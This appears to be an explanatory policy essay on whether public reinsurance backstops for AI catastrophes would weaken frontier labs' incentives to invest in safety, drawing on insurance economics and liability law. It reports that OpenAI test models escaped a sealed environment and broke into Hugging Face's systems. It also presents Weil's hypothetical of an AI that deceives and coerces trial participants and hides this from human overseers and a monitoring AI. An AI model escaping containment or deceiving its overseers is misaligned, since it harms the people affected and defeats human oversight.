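# Would public reinsurance backstops weaken frontier AI labs' incentives to invest in safety?

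## What a public backstop is and who pays today

A public reinsurance backstop is a government's commitment, made before any disaster, to pay insured losses above a stated amount. The United States created one for nuclear accidents in 1957 and another for terrorism in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Britain set up a terrorism scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombings in London. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces all three to private insurers' refusal to carry the worst losses unless a government took the top layer (*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026). Since 2025, insurers, researchers and policy analysts have proposed similar arrangements for AI catastrophes.

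An old objection from insurance economics applies to the proposals. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide for themselves how much to spend on testing, security and monitoring. They spend partly because an accident would cost them money. If the government covers the largest losses, labs may do less to prevent them.

In 2026, insurers began excluding AI from standard business policies. That July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The damage was small, but nobody had settled who would pay for a larger incident of this kind.

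### Insurance in layers

Insurers rarely carry a large risk alone. They divide it into layers, and each layer starts to pay only when the one below it runs out. The part that the insured company must pay itself is its retention. A layer's attachment point is the size of loss at which it starts to pay. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to cover part of the claims they owe. A public backstop makes the government the reinsurer of last resort, covering the top layer.

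The tower below uses invented figures for a single lab.

| Layer | What it covers | Share of a $300 million loss | Share of a $5 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's retention | First $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Insurer | Next $400 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| Private reinsurer | Next $1.5 billion | Nothing | $1.5 billion |
| Government | Everything above $2 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |

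In the $5 billion case, the lab pays its $100 million and the insurer owes the other $4.9 billion. The insurer then recovers $1.5 billion from its reinsurer and $3 billion from the government, which never deals with the lab. The insurer bears the remaining $400 million.

Moral hazard is the fall in care that follows when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose, in the same tower example, that a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of the $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It would save society an average of $50 million a year (1% of $5 billion), so it is worth buying at any yearly cost below that. A lab with no insurance and enough money to pay the whole $5 billion would keep the full saving, so it would buy the measure.

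The insured lab directly saves only $1 million of the $50 million, through its retention. The insurer and the reinsurer save another $19 million, which the lab gets back only if they notice the new measure and lower the premium to match. The government saves the remaining $30 million, which gives the lab no reason to act unless the government also charges a price that falls when the risk falls. Without such a price, the lab would turn down a measure costing $25 million a year, even though it would be well worth having.

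Private insurance also creates moral hazard, but insurers can limit it by inspecting, setting conditions and raising prices. The dispute over public backstops is largely about whether anyone does this for the top layer. The example also assumes that the lab could pay $5 billion, and much depends on that assumption.

### Backstop, indemnity, cap, bailout, loan guarantee

People use "backstop" for several arrangements that affect a lab's incentives differently. The $5 billion accident helps to separate them.

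With a reinsurance backstop, the lab stays legally liable for the whole sum and the government reimburses the insurer for the top $3 billion. This requires a private insurer that has sold the lab a policy and has its own money at stake in the layers below. With a direct indemnity, the government promises the lab that it will pay the damages the lab owes, so no private company needs to look at how the lab operates.

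A liability cap, unlike a backstop, limits what the injurer can be made to pay. If an accident causes $5 billion in losses and the law caps the lab's liability at $1 billion, victims bear the other $4 billion unless some other fund compensates them. A cap can therefore weaken the lab's incentive to be careful even if it costs the treasury nothing.

In a bailout, the government decides to rescue a company that is already failing. The company pays no premium and agrees to no conditions in advance, though companies that expect a rescue may take less care. Under a loan guarantee, the government repays lenders if the borrower defaults, which can happen even if the borrower has never harmed anyone.

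Real programmes mix these elements. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the American nuclear scheme, in which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both.

The best-known case of confusion came from OpenAI. On 5 November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance data-centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied "Exactly", an exchange that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) later quoted in a letter to the company. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*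 reports Friar saying that a guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against the same equity. She was describing a loan guarantee, which has nothing to do with who compensates the victims of an accident.

Friar withdrew the word the same evening, saying it had "muddied the point". Albergotti (2025) noted in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that many listeners had already taken it as a request for a bank-style rescue. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had to deny that any bailout was coming.

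The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of AI on a podcast, "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort." Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout* compared the two remarks and observed that an average listener might take them for one request. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres and should fail if it made bad business decisions. According to CIOL's *Let the market decide*, he said the state's role as last-resort insurer applied to catastrophes such as a nation-scale AI cyberattack. The distinction between the two kinds of support is sound, and only catastrophe cover concerns a reinsurance backstop. Warren was unpersuaded that OpenAI did not want guarantees, pointing out that in October 2025 it had urged the government to offer grants, loans and loan guarantees for building up American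 manufacturing.

### Who would pay for an AI disaster now

If a widely used model failed in thousands of companies at once and people were hurt, many of the victims would sue the businesses that deployed it. Those businesses would then file claims with their own insurers.

For now, some of those insurers would have to pay. Most business policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover losses from it by default, which the industry calls silent coverage. Trout and colleagues say the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under silent coverage, where no insurer has priced it.

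That cover is shrinking. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and that state insurance commissioners have approved over 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley proposed wording that bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used. Some insurers may not use the exclusions they obtain; AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. An October 2025 industry chart reproduced by CSIS marks about 80% of its combinations of AI risk and insurance line as excluded, but still lists cover for bodily injury and physical property damage as available under ordinary liability policies.

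Specialist AI insurance policies are still small. Armilla AI offers cover of up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers pool incident data and agree on standards. Trout works at AIUC, which would gain from such a market. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose May 2026 argument CSIS discusses, are less worried. They expect a dedicated market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance, and note that existing policies are already paying some AI claims.

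A business that had to compensate victims might try to recover the money from the lab, but its contract would usually limit how much it could recover. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at whatever the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other model providers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Such a clause binds only the customer. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke in, so no cap applied to its claim, but it also had no agreed remedy. It asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences. As of CSIS's account in September 2026, OpenAI had not agreed.

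Labs have little insurance for claims that do reach them. People familiar with OpenAI's policy told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that the company had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another person put the figure significantly lower, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and all of them agreed that it fell far short of the claims the company might face. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, which is an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. A captive brings in no outside capital, so the lab's shareholders still bear the loss.

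Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was drawing on internal resources to help fund the payment. CSIS treats the whole amount as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, but EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much Anthropic will pay directly. Either way, the case shows that a lab can absorb a loss of this size without much insurance. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because a company can negotiate a copyright settlement and plan for the payment.

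Private insurers stop at a few hundred million dollars of cover because many AI losses could occur at once and the risk is hard to price. Insurers rely on holding many risks that rarely go wrong together. But three providers' models account for over 80% of AI deployments, by Trout and colleagues' count, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, has said that insurers cannot afford a single mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers also cannot see how a customer uses AI or whether its safeguards work, so any price they set is close to a guess.

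Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage, and they regard larger ones as possible. OpenAI's reported insurance would cover 0.3% of that $100 billion. The lab would then have to pay from its own assets, and once those ran out it would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the rest of what it owed. Victims would go uncompensated, or taxpayers would fund disaster relief that nobody had promised or priced in advance.

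### What governments have decided

US officials have mostly said that labs should carry the liability themselves. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies. "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves," he told CNBC (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and Sacks both argue existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent's statements fairly plainly rule out a liability cap or an indemnity, but they are harder to apply to a reinsurance backstop, which leaves the lab liable and changes who ultimately bears the insurer's losses.

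Existing law may not settle who is liable when an AI model causes harm. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a model acts on its own, and courts have few precedents for dividing blame between a model's developer and its user. The law professor Gabriel Weil said an AI agent might act in ways that would be criminal for a person, and still "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In Congress, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, and Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even when they had taken reasonable care.

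On 9 October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to report incidents and repair the harm or face consequences. It took a softer tone on 12 November, when it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for the next twelve months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report them (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The recommendation concerns enforcement by agencies. It does not stop a victim from suing, and it commits no public money.

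No government appears to have enacted a backstop for AI losses. CSIS, which reviewed American, European and Chinese policy in September 2026, describes a US federal backstop only as a proposal and finds that the US government has taken no position on whether AI insurance should expand. China has gone furthest. Four of its agencies issued guidelines in March 2026 calling for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI, but CSIS mentions no threshold above which the state must pay. Existing terrorism insurance programmes might cover a small part of the risk, since the American one extends to cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. That could include a terrorist group using AI to attack a power grid, but probably not a model escaping from a lab during a test.

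Critics of a backstop argue that labs would spend less on preventing their largest losses if they didn't have to pay for them. Others reply that labs could never pay those losses anyway and already expect the government to step in, so a backstop would barely reduce the incentive they have now. Supporters argue that a well-designed backstop would increase safety spending, because it would encourage private insurers to cover losses below the backstop's threshold and let the government require safety measures in return for coverage.

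## The case that a backstop would reduce safety spending

The case against a backstop rests on five claims:

1. Labs spend on safety partly because they would have to pay for the harm they cause.
2. A backstop takes away the largest of those payments.
3. The price of the backstop will not follow each lab's own conduct.
4. Insurers, lenders and shareholders will watch a lab less closely when they have less to lose.
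5. Labs that bear less risk will also build and release more systems, and sooner.

The claim about price carries the most weight, because a premium that followed each lab's risk would preserve its reason to be careful.

### Labs pay for harm, so they try to prevent it

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, illustrates the reasoning in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) with a company that must pay for any accident it causes. The company can spend $1,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 7%. This lowers its expected damages by $3,000 (3% of $100,000), so it takes the precaution.

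Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, leaving a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. If the company pays for all of the harm, its expected cost is *x + p(x)h*, which is also the expected cost to society. The company keeps spending until another dollar of precaution would save less than a dollar of expected damages, and society would want it to stop at the same point.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) applies this reasoning to frontier labs. Training and releasing a powerful model puts other people at risk, and liability makes the developer treat that risk as a cost. Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove it was negligent. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so regulators can do little more than require existing practices. A lab that would have to pay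 for harm even after following all those practices has a reason to look for better ones.

However, liability may explain only a little of what labs spend on safety. Customers can abandon an unreliable product whether or not anyone sues. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes an opposing pressure from competition, a winner-take-most race that pushes labs to put capabilities ahead of safety. Critics of a backstop can reply that liability is most likely to matter for the accidents a backstop would cover, because market pressure for safety is weakest there. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that markets provide too little discipline for catastrophes that don't arise from a customer's use of a product.

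### A backstop takes away the largest payments

Relieving a lab of a payment does not by itself make it careless, because a premium can replace the payment. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analysed insurers that can observe a customer's care separately from those that cannot. Shavell's later paper illustrates the difference with numbers.

If the insurer can see whether the company has taken the $1,000 precaution, it charges $10,000 for full cover without the precaution and $7,000 with it. The company spends $1,000 to save $3,000, as it would have done with no insurance. The company still has this incentive if the insurer can check only after an accident, as long as the insurer can then refuse to pay a careless customer.

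If the insurer can never check whether the company takes the precaution, a fully covered company has no reason to take it, so the insurer has to charge $10,000. The company may do better with only $60,000 of cover. It would then pay $40,000 of any loss itself, so the precaution would save it an average of $1,200 and be worth taking. The insurer can therefore charge for a 7% risk, which comes to $4,200. Including the precaution and uninsured losses, the company's expected cost is $8,000 instead of $10,000. Buyers therefore often choose to stay partly exposed. In Shavell's model they still take some care, though usually less than would be best for society.

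That restraint depends on buyers paying for their own carelessness through the premium. Louis Kaplow's *Incentives and Government Relief for Risk* (1989, final version 1991) analyzes what happens when the government instead pays an amount *r* of any loss out of general taxes and people can insure the rest privately.

When insurers can observe care, people insure all of the loss that the government doesn't cover, and their premium reflects only that part. They therefore choose their spending on precautions, *x*, to minimise *x + p(x)(h − r)*, where *p(x)* is the probability of a loss, *h* is its size and *r* is the amount the government pays. The more the government pays, the less care they take, although the best choice for society still minimises *x + p(x)h*. If the government paid $80,000 of the $100,000 loss in Shavell's example, the $1,000 precaution would lower the private premium by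 only 3% of $20,000, or $600, so nobody would take it.

Kaplow shows that even a little government relief makes matters worse when insurers cannot observe how careful buyers are, although private insurance then covers only part of the loss anyway. Suppose the best amount of cover is $60,000 and the government provides $30,000 of it free. Buyers will generally buy more than another $30,000 of private cover, because the extra cover makes them less careful and the government bears part of the cost of that carelessness.

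Kaplow's result applies to relief given without charging a risk-based premium. He writes that government insurance sold at an actuarially fair price, one equal to the buyer's expected claims, would have "wholly different effects". He also assumes that people can buy as much private cover as they want at a fair price, which frontier labs cannot do.

A more basic objection is that a lab might never have been able to make the payments that a backstop takes away. If Shavell's company had no insurance and only $20,000 in assets, it could lose no more than $20,000, and the precaution would again be worth $600 to it. A free government promise to pay the other $80,000 would not change its incentive. The objection is weaker for a lab such as Google DeepMind, whose parent company has far more to lose.

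### The government's price will not follow a lab's conduct

George Priest, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that governments rarely charge careless policyholders more than careful ones, which suggests that a careless lab might pay no more than a careful one for a public backstop. In *The Government, the Market, and the Problem of Catastrophic Loss* (1996), he first describes how private insurers reduce risk, then considers whether a government could do the same.

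Insurers pool risks, which makes their total losses easier to predict. Priest argues that this depends more on the risks being independent than on the size of the pool, which is why pollsters can estimate the votes of 80 million people from a sample of about 1,000. He therefore disputes the common assumption that a government pools risks best because its pool is the largest. Losses from a catastrophe aren't independent, because it hits many policyholders at once. A private insurer can limit how much of one catastrophe it covers, but a government that offers cover has to offer it to everyone who wants it.

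Insurers also sort their customers by risk. Young men pay more for car insurance, so some of them drive less or take more care. Governments typically charge everybody an average price, because they are committed to treating citizens alike and their managers gain nothing by telling good risks from bad. When a public scheme runs short of money, Priest says, it usually cuts benefits across the board and leaves the price differences alone. Governments also use deductibles and exclusions less, which leave customers to bear part of their losses, because voters want the benefits.

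In the earlier tower example, a measure that halved the chance of the $5 billion accident would save the government $30 million a year. If five labs shared an average premium that just covered the government's expected costs, the lab that took the measure would save $6 million a year and its four competitors would save the other $24 million. To give that lab more of the savings, officials would have to declare some labs more dangerous than others, with almost no record of past losses to support them.

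Priest's argument is mostly theoretical. He concedes that it is hard to demonstrate empirically, because government programmes have shaped the American market since the New Deal. He also compares governments with private insurers, but no private insurer is offering cover for the worst AI losses. His opponents' best reply draws on his own recommendation that governments, if they will not end disaster aid, charge risk-based premiums in advance and use deductibles and exclusions. This suggests he thinks governments are able to do so.

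### Insurers, lenders and shareholders will watch less

Anyone who stands to lose money on a lab has a reason to check how it operates. Trout argues that this reason is especially strong for insurers that cover rare, severe losses. They cannot average these losses over many policies, so they have to model how accidents might happen, monitor the lab and insist on safeguards. Trout wants labs to carry more insurance, but his reasoning depends on insurers having a lot at stake, so critics can use it against a public backstop.

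In the tower, the lab and its private insurers together pay the first $2 billion of any loss, so they want to prevent an accident that large. But they pay the same amount whether the loss reaches $5 billion or $50 billion. They would therefore have little financial reason to fund a measure that only limits the size of an extreme accident, such as a reliable way to shut down a model that has already spread through customers' systems.

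Priest thinks that even the possibility of government help weakens private discipline. If one earthquake could ruin an insurer, it has good reason to demand strong buildings, but less reason if the state may end up paying through aid to victims or through the guarantee funds that cover insolvent insurers.

A large enough court judgment could make a lab's shares worthless and leave too little to repay its debts, so shareholders and lenders also have some reason to ask about safety before they invest or lend. They have less reason to ask if government-backed insurance would pay the judgment.

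However, a backstop can reduce private monitoring only if some is already happening, and private insurers carry little of the labs' catastrophic risk today. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose scepticism Trout sets out to answer, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce the risk. Critics of a backstop have to assume that private monitoring is useful, because otherwise losing it would do no harm. If a backstop led insurers to sell nearly $2 billion of cover beneath it, they would have more at stake than they do now.

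### Cheaper risk also means more deployment

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do, which they call the activity level. In Shavell's examples, a driver affects the risk of an accident by paying attention to the road and by choosing how many miles to drive. A shipping company affects the risk of an oil spill through its precautions and the amount of oil it ships. For a frontier lab, care includes testing a model before release and protecting it from theft. Activity includes how many models the lab trains, how widely it deploys them and how soon.

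Total risk can therefore rise even while safety spending rises. A lab that spends 50% more on safety but deploys three times as many AI agents may be more dangerous than before.

Suppose releasing a system creates a 2% yearly chance of the $5 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million a year, with $60 million of it in the government's layer. If the government charges nothing, the lab faces at most $40 million of that cost through its retention and private premiums. It would release a system that earned it $70 million a year, even if the system benefited no one else.

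Shavell points out that full insurance at a full price would prevent this, even if the insurer knew nothing about the customer's care. The premium would cover all the expected harm, so the customer would stop expanding once further activity was worth less than the extra premium. The insurer would only have to observe how much the customer did, which is usually easier than observing how careful it was.

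Trout argues that premiums based on crude measures such as company size and scale of deployment would restrain the AI race even if they ignored a lab's precautions. Defenders of a backstop can therefore reasonably answer that one with this kind of charge might do little to encourage excessive deployment.

Current American law also restrains activity less than Shavell's model assumes. A victim usually has to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, and Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that declining to build or release a system does not count as a precaution. A lab that took reasonable care could therefore expand without becoming liable for most of the extra harm, so a backstop would remove less restraint than it would in Shavell's model.

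Supporters of rapid deployment might add that AI brings benefits that labs aren't paid for. Weil would reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He sees letting developers escape the cost of their risks as a badly targeted subsidy.

### Weil's proposal to enlarge liability

Weil wants to increase labs' liability for catastrophic risk. Ordinary damages cannot deter labs from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt them or leave no working courts, so he would make them pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they have been taking it.

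He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants, then hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer could never pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, but expecting such awards would give it a reason to make one less likely.

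Weil would combine these damages with strict liability and mandatory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. To deploy a model, a lab would have to persuade an insurer to cover it or raise enough capital to insure itself.

A liability cap works directly against this plan. A $1 billion cap that applied to punitive damages would cut the clinical-trial award by about half. A backstop would leave the award intact, but the government might pay part of it. Weil wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe "either directly or via private insurance", and he rejects the American nuclear scheme as a model because it passes the largest losses to the public. He thinks such a scheme makes no sense for AI, whatever its merits for nuclear power, because nobody knows how to make AI safe in the way regulators can make power plants safe.

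The government could reduce the conflict with a backstop by refusing to cover punitive damages, which American law already sometimes bars private insurers from covering. Labs would then still pay for near misses, and public money would compensate the victims of an actual catastrophe. Weil also contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, which lists government backstops as one possible arrangement for the most extreme AI risks, though contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

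American courts might not award the punitive damages Weil proposes. They generally require malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to go far above the compensation, but the clinical-trial award is 200 times that amount. They have no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. The plan would also work poorly if labs expected few near misses. Weil accepted this limit in a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and he acknowledged that labs might learn to eliminate small accidents without doing much about large ones.

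### Why a cheap backstop might become permanent

A backstop that is sensibly priced at first may not stay that way. The labs and insurers that benefit would be few, and each would have a lot to gain, so they could organise whenever a legislature considered raising the price or ending the scheme. Each taxpayer would gain very little by opposing them, and might not notice the cost until a disaster. Private insurers would also struggle to compete with underpriced government cover. After some years, there might be no insurer ready to take it over, and legislators would find the scheme harder to end.

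Priest argues that the managers of a public scheme might give in to political pressure for wide eligibility and generous benefits because, unlike private insurers, they do not profit from pricing risks accurately and checking claims. His example is American farm disaster aid, in which committees that included local farmers set the expected crop yields on which payments depended. He suspects that government insurance systematically moves money towards riskier activities.

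Frontier labs may find it harder than farmers to win such favours, because Bessent has refused to shield them from liability. A legislature could also give a backstop an expiry date, or raise its attachment point each year so that private insurers gradually took on more of the risk. But the beneficiaries could still lobby for an extension when the backstop was due to expire.

Governments would still face political pressure to provide disaster aid if they refused to create a backstop. Priest himself calls it "fanciful" to imagine a modern government giving up the political gains from such aid.

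## The case that labs have little incentive to lose

A backstop can make a lab less careful only by removing a payment that the lab expected to make. Some defenders of a backstop think labs expect to make few such payments, because a catastrophe would bankrupt them or lead to a government rescue. If so, labs try to avoid catastrophes mainly for other reasons, which a backstop would not change.

### A company cannot lose more than it has

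*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of harm, but the company takes only $100 million of it into account because it can't lose more than it has. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of this effect. If a backstop paid only for harm beyond what a lab could pay itself, the lab would have as much to lose from an accident as before.

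Being judgment-proof also makes insurance look like poor value. If Shavell's injurer bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that the injurer could not have paid for anyway. This may be one reason labs insure so little of what they might owe.

How much care an injurer with limited assets takes depends on the legal rule. Suppose the injurer with $30,000 can spend $1,000 to cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 7%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves an expected $900 (3% of $30,000), so it isn't worth taking. Under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would count the precaution as reasonable care, taking it saves an expected $3,000 (10% of $30,000), so the injurer takes it. American law mostly requires victims to prove negligence, so it may keep labs careful even about some harm they couldn't pay for. But this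 works only for precautions that a court would expect, and frontier AI has few settled standards.

Even a judgment-proof company has its own assets to lose, and insurance can protect those too. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must by law carry $1 billion of insurance. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its staff, the utility may spend less on training than it would with its own $200 million at risk. A backstop that helped labs buy full insurance could have the same effect, unless each lab kept a substantial retention.

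Some catastrophes might leave no court to award damages and no company to pay them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem and notes that governments could not pay either. The threat of a lawsuit does not deter labs from risking human extinction, so a backstop could not weaken deterrence of that risk.

Similar reasoning leads some people to accept liability caps. If a company has $10 billion, a $50 billion cap doesn't reduce its incentive to be careful, because it could not pay more than $10 billion anyway. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes setting a cap well above what developers could pay and requiring them to insure up to it. The company would then pay premiums that reflected $50 billion of possible harm, and would have more reason to be careful than under unlimited liability with no insurance.

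Trout also suggests that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would lead AI developers to build less without making them more careful. The paper includes no measurements to support that figure. Building less would also reduce the risk, so a cap could make a catastrophe more likely by leading developers to build more, even if it had no effect on how careful they are.

### The promise that nobody has priced

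Charity hazard is the tendency to take less care when expecting a bailout or disaster relief that nobody has promised. Governments create it because, Trout argues, they cannot credibly commit to letting a critical industry collapse or leaving disaster victims without relief. They therefore already carry the risk of an AI catastrophe without collecting a premium.

Altman's podcast remark about an insurer of last resort suggests that at least one lab's chief executive expects this. He made the remark to the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October 2025, nearly three weeks before Friar mentioned a backstop. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Cowen says the federal government insures nuclear plants because people are nervous about them, even though they may be quite safe, and asks whether AI companies will end up in the same position.

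Altman answered that the government is the insurer of last resort for anything big enough, whether or not it has formally agreed to be, as financial crises had shown. He thought it might write the insurance policies for nuclear power, but he did not expect it to do so for AI. Cowen replied that last-resort insurance was inevitable and that he worried about the government becoming the "insurer of first resort", which Altman didn't want either.

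An insurer of first resort would sell the lab its basic policy, replacing the private companies in the lower layers of the insurance tower. A public reinsurance backstop puts only the government's role as insurer of last resort into a contract. Altman and Cowen both assumed the government would play that role, and neither mentioned what labs should pay for it.

If labs already have an implicit promise of public support, making it explicit might add little moral hazard and could bring the public something in return. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, transparency rules and premiums.

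However, government aid after a disaster doesn't always benefit the company that caused it. If the government compensates victims and then recovers the money from the lab, the lab saves nothing. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the companies responsible seem to have received quite limited charity, although they relied on public emergency services and funds. A lab would gain more from a rescue, a cheap loan or a generous government contract.

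In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Leicht doubts that such a rescue would come. Governments bail out companies that matter politically. The US rescued its carmakers in 2008–09 because of their jobs and Lockheed in 1971 because of its military value. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, most of them in California, which is not a swing state. Other companies could take over its data centres and hire its staff. AI is also unpopular, so a bailout would be too. Leicht was writing about a lab that runs out of money, but a lab that had just caused a disaster would presumably be even less popular.

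Leicht also thinks OpenAI benefits from merely seeming too big to fail, because this reassures investors and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw support. Charity hazard also depends on the expectation of a rescue, so labs might take too little care even if no rescue ever came.

But a lab that only hopes for a rescue still has more to lose from an accident than one with a guarantee. In the tower example, a measure that halved the chance of a $5 billion accident saved an average of $30 million a year in the top layer. Suppose a lab could afford to pay for that layer itself but sees a 30% chance that the government would do so. The lab would still expect the measure to save it $21 million a year. A free and certain backstop would reduce that saving to zero. The claim that a backstop changes little is therefore persuasive only if labs are already nearly sure of a rescue.

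### Reasons for care that a backstop leaves alone

Labs also have reasons other than damages to avoid accidents, such as attracting customers. Models sometimes hallucinate, or present invented information as fact, and Trout thinks this has slowed their adoption in areas such as finance. A lab that solved the problem could win customers from its competitors.

Shavell points out that regulation can work on a company with few assets if the company has to comply before it may operate. He adds that people with too little money to fear a lawsuit may still fear prison. A backstop for civil damages would leave both regulation and the threat of prison in place.

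Employees have influence because much of a lab's value lies in what they know, and California law lets them leave for a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. They were defending a chief executive, but employees could make the same threat over safety. Fortune (2026) reported that some senior leaders and many employees at Anthropic signed a letter that year calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development.

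Some founders also say they fear what they are building. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Anyone who believes that has reasons to be careful that no insurance policy could remove. Trout guesses that if OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of a major accident, Altman and Musk would behave much as they do now. This is only an intuition, but it suggests that a lab's leaders are not driven mainly by how much the lab could be made to pay.

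On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights, the files that contain the trained model. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

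Anthropic accepted this commercial cost in a competitive market, though no accident or lawsuit had forced it to. The decision fits the company's history. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

The delay is weaker evidence about liability. Anthropic's stock had begun trading only 11 days before the announcement, so its shareholders had a lot to lose from a stolen or misbehaving model, including through lawsuits. Amodei's stated reasons don't show whether he would have made the same decision if a backstop had covered the largest claims.

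Commercial motives may also have played a part. Analysts at Fudan University interpret Anthropic's emphasis on safety as a way to strengthen its market position. When the company earlier proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A backstop would leave both commercial and moral motives for caution intact, but a company might drop a commercial strategy once it no longer helped the business. After Anthropic made smaller, temporary changes of pace earlier in 2026, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

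Labs may still neglect catastrophic risks, because market pressure for safety is weakest there. Trout points to news reports that leading labs rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or completed them only after releasing a model. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety research more priority.

A careless lab can also damage its industry's reputation while bearing only part of the harm. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years, including those of companies that had no part in the accident. As for founders' fears, Trout thinks the lab that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Founders may also respond to their fears by going faster if they believe the winner of the race will decide humanity's future.

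### How much a lab could pay

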